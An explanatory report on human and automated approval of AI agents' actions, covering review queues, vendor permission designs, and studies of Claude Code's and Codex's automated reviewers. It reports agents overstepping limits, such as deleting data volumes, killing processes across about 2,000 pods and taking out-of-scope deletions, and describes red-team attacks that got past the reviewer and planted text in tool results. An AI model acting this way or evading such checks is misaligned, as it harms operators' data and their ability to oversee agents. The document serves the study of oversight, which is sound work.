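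Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the agent on two staged faults. Takayama first removed a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan but could not carry it out, because restoring such a rule was not among the operations AWS supported. The second fault was in a network route. The agent asked for approval, added the route, and the application recovered.

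AWS builds the limits of each approval into the agent's credentials. The customer gives the agent a role that sets the most it could ever do. AWS's ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows nearly everything except changes to accounts and identities. But when an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on those resources, so the agent can't use them for anything else if it changes its plan. The agent therefore gets much narrower permissions than it would by inheriting an engineer's, as Kiro did.

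According to AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent also refuses to delete resources, even if the role permits it and the operator approves. AWS wants people to make deletions with their own credentials. Podala Narasimha bars agents from deleting production services for much the same reason, and prefers a proposed change that a person reviews and merges. At the online shop, AWS's agent could only recommend deleting "orders-old". Refusing deletions keeps the most dangerous requests out of the queue, but an engineer might still follow the recommendation without checking it, as an Amazon engineer did in March with advice from an outdated wiki.

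### The arithmetic of a busy queue

A reviewer who averages 90 seconds per request can clear 40 an hour. Requests can still back up when 39 arrive an hour, because they come in bunches, some take longer than others, and the reviewer cannot use a lull to get ahead on requests that haven't arrived.

The simplest standard model assumes random arrivals, random review times and one reviewer who takes requests in order. If the reviewer can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. If reviews average a minute and a half, the reviewer can clear 40 an hour. With 30 arrivals an hour, the mean time to a decision is then 6 minutes. With 38, about a quarter more, it is 30 minutes, five times as long. At 60 an hour the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 20 every hour. After three hours 60 requests are waiting, and the next one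 will wait 90 minutes for its review to start.

These delays can make review cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, deleting "orders-old" immediately carried an expected loss of $20,000, and the outage cost $1,000 a minute. A perfect reviewer would prevent that loss, but a 6-minute queue would add $6,000 in outage costs, and a 30-minute queue would add $30,000, more than the loss prevented.

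Cutting each review to 30 seconds raises capacity to 120 an hour. With 60 requests arriving an hour, the mean time to a decision falls to one minute and the backlog disappears. But the reviewer now spends only a third as long on each request, and approving everything unread would improve these figures further. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends monitoring the number of waiting requests. That would reveal a growing backlog, but not whether a queue was short because reviews were rushed.

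Teams can shorten the wait without shortening the 90-second reviews. A second reviewer on the same queue reduces the mean wait at 60 requests an hour to about three and a half minutes. Alternatively, rules that let half the requests run unreviewed would leave one reviewer with 30 an hour and a 6-minute wait. AWS also suggests a middle risk tier, whose actions run without approval while operators are notified. An automated filter rejects clear policy violations before they reach a person.

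Real incidents are likely to be worse than the model predicts. Several agents may react to the same fault at once, so requests are not independent, and a reviewer who is also answering phone calls needs more than 90 seconds.

### Who reviews, and what silence means

The incident commander may have the most authority but the least time to review requests. AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to secondary reviewers. Elastic lets any authorised reviewer resume a paused workflow, but warns that a team with more than a few pending requests needs an inbox showing the age, owner, severity and target of each. Without one, engineers may not know a repair is waiting for their approval.

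These designs do not fit the reviewer into an incident command structure. The incident commander could name a reviewer at the start, choosing someone who is not making repairs. The commander would still set priorities, and the reviewer would judge individual actions. This reviewer would have time to read requests but might not know that a colleague is about to take a second machine out of service, so they would also need a current list of other changes.

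Adding approvers on Azure carries a risk because they must be administrators, who can also create hooks, which are custom checks on the agent's tool calls. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even a rule that Microsoft otherwise treats as an absolute ban. An organisation that wants more approvers available at night has to give each of them that power.

If nobody answers a request, what happens next depends on its deadline. Elastic's pause has no default deadline, so a request can wait indefinitely. The sample workflow limits the whole run to 30 minutes, and Elastic tells customers to confirm how their own version behaves when time runs out. The limit has to account for how busy the queue is. In the model, if no requests left the queue early, about 37% would take longer than 30 minutes at 38 arrivals an hour, compared with fewer than 1% at 30 arrivals an hour.

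Failing closed suits the deletion of "orders-old", because the shop can delete the volume an hour later but may be unable to recover it once it is deleted. It also suits repairs based on evidence that quickly goes out of date. It is less suitable when an intruder is copying customer records, because more records leak every minute without a decision.

Huynh and colleagues' system treats that situation separately. Fixed rules grade each alert. A medium-risk alert waits for a person, but a high-risk one may go straight to containment, because the grade describes the attack rather than the response, and waiting does more harm when the attack is severe. The response can be as mild as a temporary block that the system can undo. The system also checks the address against a protected list when the alert comes in and again just before acting, because many people on a campus may share one address,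 and blocking it would cut them all off.

In *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a security agent can quarantine an inbox once an automated reviewer has checked the evidence, but a person must approve irreversible actions. The agent must also supply a script for undoing each action it proposes. Reversibility can be hard to judge. The paper counts disconnecting a machine as irreversible, presumably because reconnecting it would not recover the work lost while it was offline. Elsewhere, the paper requires a person to approve every change to infrastructure, which contradicts the automatic quarantine.

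The paper also reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle ending in human approval, but its timing table ends when the recommendation is ready for the analyst, so it leaves out the time the analyst takes to decide. If the review took 90 seconds, the cycle would take about 96 seconds, and making the agent faster would hardly shorten it.

Someone who authorises a containment action in advance chooses the action, its permitted targets and its duration before the incident. By contrast, a timeout that approves actions by default lets through whatever the reviewer did not reach, so more actions run unexamined as the queue gets longer. Elastic's advice is "don't convert silence into approval." For urgent containment, a short block that lapses unless a person extends it avoids the delay and still leaves any longer interruption for them to decide. For everything else, the remedy is to refuse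 the action at the deadline and alert another reviewer.

### How queues drain, and how actions get past them

Reviewers who have seen too many harmless requests start approving new ones without reading them. The main remedy for this approval fatigue is to send people fewer requests. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks and then automate the kinds of action they consistently approve. But reviewers may have approved those actions consistently because the agent was right or because they had stopped reading the requests. Elastic also suggests measuring whether the service improved after each action and how often engineers had to reverse one, since this evidence does not depend on the reviewer's attention.

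Reviewers are tempted to approve in bulk when 60 requests are waiting, but this can let through conflicting actions, as in He and Yu's example. Tying each approval to an exact call does not prevent this if the screen has a "select all" button, because one click can then issue 60 valid approvals. The screen should exclude high-risk requests from bulk selection. When actions belong together, the agent can submit them as one plan so the reviewer judges their combined effect.

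A looping agent or an attacker can also flood the queue, hiding a dangerous request among trivial ones. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. OpenPort applies its rate limit before it creates a draft, so excess requests never reach the reviewer. But the limit in its sample software is 240 requests a minute for each credential and network address. If all 240 were writes awaiting approval, a reviewer would need six hours to get through them. That limit protects the server, but the reviewer needs a much lower one. Zhu and colleagues recommend separate limits for individual tools. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which hands the incident to a person after repeated refusals or failed repairs.

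An approval can go stale because the system has changed or because people no longer want the action. Podala Narasimha's design makes approvals expire but doesn't compare the system's current state with its earlier state. OpenPort can make that comparison, but its four draft statuses don't include "expired", so an old request can wait indefinitely. A system needs both protections, because conditions can change within two minutes of an approval, and after a day a matching snapshot is weak evidence that anyone still wants the action.

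Standing permissions let actions skip the queue because someone approved a similar one before. AWS accepts them for routine work if each covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and if administrators can inspect and revoke it. High-risk actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation, and nobody should grant permission for every future operation of a given type. AWS's own agent may offer a form of standing permission. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a technical reference entry, ties each decision to one request and one paused tool call, but its sample button labels include both "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader", and it does not define "broader".

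Rules can also cover one action and miss another with the same effect, as the PocketOS agent's rule about git commands did. Microsoft warns that its patterns for shell commands do not cover Python scripts, so an administrator who bans deletions in shell commands has to write a separate rule for Python. It is safer to restrict the effect at the system that would carry it out. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes rules ban both deleting a service and reducing it to zero copies, since customers lose the service either way. AWS instead allows only the operations on its list. That blocks harmful actions nobody thought to ban, but it also blocked the harmless repair in Takayama's first test.

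### Which remedies developers have tested

Most of the published tests check whether the software follows its own rules. Zhu and colleagues ran 20 unit tests on a small sample program with synthetic data. Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts on a single computer and did not run a long-term trial with working administrators. Their results support the claim that a gate can hold an action and release it after approval. The tests do not measure how often a reviewer would refuse a bad request, and the software could have passed them with a reviewer who approved everything unread.

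| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hold writes until a person approves | Zhu and colleagues passed automated tests of drafts and approvals; Huynh and colleagues passed 10 of 10 approval tests |
| Limit an approval to one exact operation | Takayama inspected AWS's restricted credentials and completed one approved repair; Podala Narasimha reports no measurements for the fingerprint |
| Check again before acting | Huynh and colleagues passed 12 of 12 tests of protected addresses and safety checks; Zhu and colleagues have yet to test the snapshot comparison |
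| Avoid repeating an action | Huynh and colleagues recovered 2 of 2 interrupted responses without a repeat; Zhu and colleagues have no dedicated test of the unique key |
| Limit requests before they enter the queue | Zhu and colleagues tested the limiter alone, without the rest of the system |
| Stop an agent after repeated failures | Podala Narasimha proposes it without measurements |
| Refuse when the deadline passes | AWS and Elastic recommend it without test results |
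| Sort requests by risk and add reviewers | AWS recommends it without test results |
| Keep standing permissions narrow | AWS recommends it without test results |
| Write rules about effects as well as commands | Podala Narasimha works through examples without running them |

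## Claude Code: what people caught at permission prompts, and the automated check that took over

Anthropic has released a large set of data on how well people judge an agent's requests in Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares people's answers to these prompts with a model's verdicts. The model did far better, and Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which the model reviews actions in the user's place, the default.

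### What users do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

As evidence that many approvals are reflexive, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap probably comes from a difference in what users are deciding. According to the product documentation, *Permission modes*, a user who wants to revise a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so a rejection can be an ordinary edit. A permission prompt usually concerns one step of work the user has already requested, so even attentive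 users would refuse fewer of those.

Settings files show more directly that people want the prompts gone. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

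The habit extends beyond Anthropic's customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python". In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and only three read them carefully.

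Reading a permission prompt carefully sometimes would not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it cannot show how often people let agents run without asking, or approve commands whose effects they can't see, without any harm.

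### The planted commands

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

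The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This directly measures approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers let through roughly five in six dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did.

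The decline may also overstate how much fatigue affects any one person. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points. People who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more of them.

It is unclear whether working engineers would do better. The testers were in an unfamiliar environment and had no data or customers of their own at risk. An engineer who recognises the name of her company's production database has more reason to stop. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The PocketOS deletion used a long identifier and did not mention production, so it would have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

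The experiment may also have been easier for the automated reviewer than real use is. The reviewer checks whether an action matches what the user asked for, and a command swapped into an unrelated prompt probably matched nothing in the request. Real overreach tends to arise from the task itself, as when an agent told to restore orders deletes a volume to free up space. Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers or the reviewer refused during the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company was also assessing its own product, in the article that announced the product's new default. Still, these flaws would have to have had a very large effect to account for the full gap of 75 percentage points.

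### Independent studies of people approving agents' actions

People have caught more in independent experiments, though they still approved many actions that went beyond what was asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Twelve of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user can welcome a phone call they didn't ask for.

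In another group, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 prompts, so seeing fewer prompts did not lead to closer attention here. But 18 prompts is a short session. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more, so Yan's result does not rule out a benefit over a full working day.

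A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked the least overreach of the three.

The information on the screen seems to matter more. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The file name and recipient look fine, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with the raw invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

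With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the action's exact settings reduced that to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. When the prompt combined the relevant events into one statement of what the action would do, the rate was 24.2%. Only 20 volunteers saw each version, and the last improvement could be due to chance. The overall fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is more convincing, although Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Compared with the conventional prompt, volunteers who saw the combined statement also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, which would halve the number of requests one person could clear from a queue.

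Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The participants only had to review requests, while the testers were also trying to get coding work done. The participants also saw bad requests often (six in 12 decisions in one study and seven in 18 in the other), while the testers saw one per session. An engineer fixing an outage is probably more like the testers, which is a reason to have someone else do the review.

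Survey evidence suggests that even careful developers often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, against 43% among those who reported none. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less closely, while those who inspected diffs of the agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The data are self-reported, and the associations do not establish causes.

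Other work warns against treating a reviewer's activity as a sign of good review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected results but did not make the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues conclude in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

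### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

By November 2026, interactive terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Many actions in this mode never reach the automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. It ignores the broadest "allow" rules, such as those for every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands through. It then permits reads and most edits to files in the project folder, where version control should let a person undo a bad edit. Most of what remains goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

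The reviewer is a separate model that receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because attackers can plant text in them. At the online shop, the reviewer would see the engineer's request to get orders working and the command to delete "orders-old". It would not see a planted log line recommending the deletion, but it also would not see who owned the volume or what was on it.

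The review has two stages. First the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model reasons through the same material before deciding again.

By default, the reviewer blocks deployments to production, mass deletion of cloud storage, and deletion of any resource that holds data unless the agent created it or the user named it, so it would probably block the deletion of "orders-old". The engineer could clear most such blocks by telling the agent what it may do, but general permission to delete things is not enough. She would have to specify both the deletion and the volume. If she did so without knowing about the accounts department's archive, the reviewer could not detect her mistake.

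After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do its work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. A person can also look through recently blocked actions and approve one for another try. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action does not run. Unattended runs usually have nobody to prompt. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, such a run ended after repeated blocks. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

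Handing a blocked action to a person helps only if that person examines it carefully. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automated reviewer blocked. If they gave prompts about blocked commands no more attention than ordinary ones, about 85% of those commands would still run. A prompt that explained the reviewer's objection might work better, but the study did not test one.

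### How often the automated reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published error rates when it introduced auto mode in March. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, it missed nine (17%). The reviewer's first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. By using a second stage, Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

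A sample of 52 is too small to establish the exact miss rate. With nine misses, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. That range also assumes the cases are typical, but Anthropic drew them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

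Even a low false-alarm rate per action adds up over a session. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. To show that the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

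Anthropic describes a case in which the reviewer stopped an agent's commands on the company's own systems before they ran. The agent had tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the small units in which Kubernetes runs programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In red-team exercises, outside testers found attacks that got past the reviewer. Anthropic's changes reduced the number that succeeded but did not eliminate them.

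### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and its access to the network. Most actions within those limits run without review, and a second agent judges requests to go outside them, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. The sandbox covered 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In manual mode, it would have asked 720 times.

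Auto-review receives more information than Claude Code's reviewer, including tool results and the messages the agent shows the user. This helps it identify what an action will affect but exposes it to planted text. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real cases. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's turn. A user may override a refusal so the agent can retry the same action once, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again.

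A sandbox suits programming better than incident response. An agent writing code can do most of its work on copies of files, but restarting a live service or changing a firewall has to affect something outside the sandbox. A repair agent with the same design would therefore send a larger share of its important actions to the reviewer.

### When the request leaves out the limits

Both companies' reviewers did badly in an independent test of operations work. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three programming agents on 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and branches. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files linked to a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The correct answer is to remove only the user's own.

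Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that were outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were inside it. It therefore blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of in-scope ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Codex's reviewer blocked fewer in-scope actions, 12 of 116, but approved 78 of 84 that were out of scope. Claude Code's verdicts also varied when Yang and colleagues gave its reviewer the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three separate rounds. It approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

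The benchmark deliberately leaves requests ambiguous, so these figures do not measure error rates in ordinary work. Of the three agents' 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that no reviewer could have known, because the rules appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. An earlier outside test of Claude Code's auto mode, summarised in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), found a miss rate as high as 81%. It also found that 36.8% of actions fell outside what the reviewer checks, and better judgement by the reviewer would not bring them under review.

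The reviewers made far fewer errors when requests stated the agent's limits. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying, for instance, that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's reviewer then missed 8% instead of 67% and wrongly blocked 2% instead of 42%. Codex's misses fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%. The agents also behaved better. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, these limits were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key, and an engineer writing instructions during an outage might not think to mention the archive.

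Rewording the request cannot fix some of the remaining errors. In one round, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, mostly because their effects seemed small or reversible. Other reviewers lacked information because they could not see tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, with its owner's name in an earlier result. In a common test procedure run with several models, showing the reviewer those results cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4% once the limits were clear. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer to protect it from planted text. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can attach its own notes to a tool result for the reviewer to read. This could partly make up for the missing information, since a note could name the owner of a job or volume.

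### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

An organisation could require both a person and the automated reviewer to approve an action, and Anthropic's experiment gives an idea of how much the person would add. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The other figures can be calculated from those by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
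|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, a person and the automated reviewer would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer would have blocked alone (89.0%), and 76 points more than a person would have.

People contributed even less than their low catch rate would suggest. If the two checks had been independent, people would have blocked 13.6% of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 16, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. They blocked only six of the 116, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands the reviewer blocked. If the 1,053 trials were independent of one another, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred experiments. The most likely explanation is that commands that look ordinary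 are hard for both people and the reviewer to catch.

This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the automated reviewer in place, but they may look less closely at a command if they know a model has already passed it. It also concerns people who have little information besides the command. A second check is most useful when the person making it knows something the first reviewer doesn't. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that users could contribute such knowledge, because the rules missing from the study's tasks were often ones that only the user knew. At the shop, someone in the accounts department who saw the name "orders-old" would know that nobody should delete it, even without any skill in judging commands.

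### Real sessions, and production work

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

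Users chose their own mode, so manual and auto mode sessions may have differed from the start. According to Vorwerck's article, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, normally uses auto mode but turns it off for work on production infrastructure, where he checks each command by hand. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, and could show more harm even if manual review is no worse than auto mode.

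The percentages also depend on how often each kind of session was flagged. If, hypothetically, Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison cannot show which mode does less harm overall. The tester study is stronger evidence because people and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

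For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense for someone like Kunsman, who knows the systems, answers for the result and has chosen to slow down, than for a tester with a coding task to finish. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. No published study has measured how many dangerous commands such people catch on their own production systems.

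A Claude Code user who follows this advice and switches to manual approval loses the automated reviewer. A user can instead stay in auto mode and write a rule that forces a prompt for certain commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a matching rule applies before the reviewer runs, so the person alone decides. Any other action in auto mode can run if the reviewer allows it or, in many cases, if a person later clears the block. The combined rate of 89.6% assumes that the person and the reviewer must both approve an action, which none of these arrangements requires. A team that wants two approvals before an agent deletes a production volume would have to add the second one itself, preferably in the system that performs the deletion.

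## What waiting for approval costs: change boards and malware removal

Most repairs are sound, but a second approval delays them along with the dangerous ones. Two kinds of evidence, both of which began before today's agents, help show how much harm the delay does. The first is surveys of how companies perform when they send software changes to a committee for approval, as many do. The second comes from Microsoft's security software, which has let customers choose whether it removes malware at once or waits for an analyst's approval.

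### Approval by people outside the team

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud group, surveys people who build and run software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), almost 1,000 people reported how often their organisation released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes failed, meaning they degraded the service and needed a fix. DORA sorted the respondents into four groups based on their answers. The best-performing group, 20% of the sample, released several times a day and restored service within an hour. The lowest-performing group, 12% of the sample, released between once a month and once every six months and took between a week and a month to restore service. Between 46% and 60% of its changes failed, compared with 0–15% in each of the other groups.

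The survey also asked about approval. In what DORA calls a heavyweight process, significant changes need the consent of a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. If half the respondents had one, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. Most organisations with a heavyweight process would therefore still be outside the lowest group.

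Companies set up these boards to prevent failures, but DORA found no evidence that organisations with formal approval had fewer of them. One sentence in the report appears to contradict this by describing heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who worked on the earlier surveys, reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that outside approval had no correlation with the failure rate. They also found that outside approval was correlated with slower restoration of service, the measure closest to incident response.

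DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release less often and put more changes into each release. A larger release has more that can break. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation but gives no figure for the effect.

The 2019 report recommends peer review instead, in which a teammate approves each change before it joins the main code, and automated tests look for faults. This keeps separation of duties without a board, and the peer review Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage is closer to this model than to a board. But the report gives no performance figure for peer review. It found that respondents who understood their approval process and trusted it to handle changes promptly were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group, but a well-run board could also meet that description.

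### What the surveys cannot separate

Part of the 2.6 figure follows almost by definition from how DORA groups organisations. One of its criteria is the time from a finished change to its release, which includes any wait for approval. An organisation whose board meets every two weeks will therefore look slow even if the board does no other harm.

Causation may also run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some boards probably exist because of earlier failures. Organisation size is another possible factor. Those with more than 5,000 employees did worse in the survey, which DORA suggests is due to heavy processes and to systems so closely connected that a change to one disturbs others. Such connections could slow a company down and also lead its managers to believe they need a board.

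The failure rate also gives a minor fault the same weight as a disaster. If a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 of them fail, its failure rate is 10%. If a board had stopped one of those 100, a change that destroyed the customer database, the rate would have been 9.9%. A survey that records failure rates in broad bands would not show the difference, although that refusal might have been worth more than everything else the board did that year.

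A separate survey suggests that the problem is sending every change to the board. *The New Change Management*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, reports that this practice had no correlation with better availability or failure rates, but that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, is compatible with this. It advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, and warns that reviewers who treat all changes equally have no attention left for the ones that need it.

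DORA's later surveys cover AI, though mostly as a tool for developing software. In the 2024 survey, according to TechTarget, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the throughput of changes and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, linked greater use of AI to higher throughput but still to more instability, meaning more failed changes and more unplanned releases to repair them. DORA had changed its method, so the sizes of the effects in the two years are not comparable.

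More instability is a reason to check changes, but higher throughput means reviewers have more changes to check. In a 2026 talk, *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, described code review as a bottleneck. Peer review, DORA's lightweight substitute for the change board, can also build up a queue.

### How Defender decides when to ask

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint protects an organisation's computers. Until September 2026, an alert started an automated investigation, which examined files, running programs and other evidence on the machine and judged each item malicious, suspicious or harmless. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, the software could then quarantine a file, kill a process, stop a service, disable a driver, or remove a scheduled task or an entry in the system's settings. These are all write actions, and customers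 chose for each group of machines which of them needed approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five settings:

| Level | What happens to a malicious file |
|---|---|
| Full | The software acts at once |
| Semi, all folders | An analyst must approve |
| Semi, core folders | An analyst must approve if the file is in an operating system folder |
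| Semi, non-temporary folders | An analyst must approve unless the file is in a temporary folder |
| No automated response | No investigation runs |

Under all three "semi" settings, action on anything merely suspicious also needed an analyst's approval. Expanding an investigation to ten or more machines from the same file or other piece of evidence needed approval too, according to Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026).

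Actions awaiting approval went to a list called the Action Center, where an analyst could read about the investigation and approve or reject each one. After seven days without an answer, the action lapsed as if someone had rejected it. This gate fails closed, which here can leave malware on the machine. Everywan, an IT company that sells managed security, points out that customers who joined before 16 August 2020 and never set up device groups were required by default to approve actions in all folders. If nobody watched the list, the software may have spent years proposing removals that expired unseen. An expired request is harder to notice than a bad approval that deletes a database.

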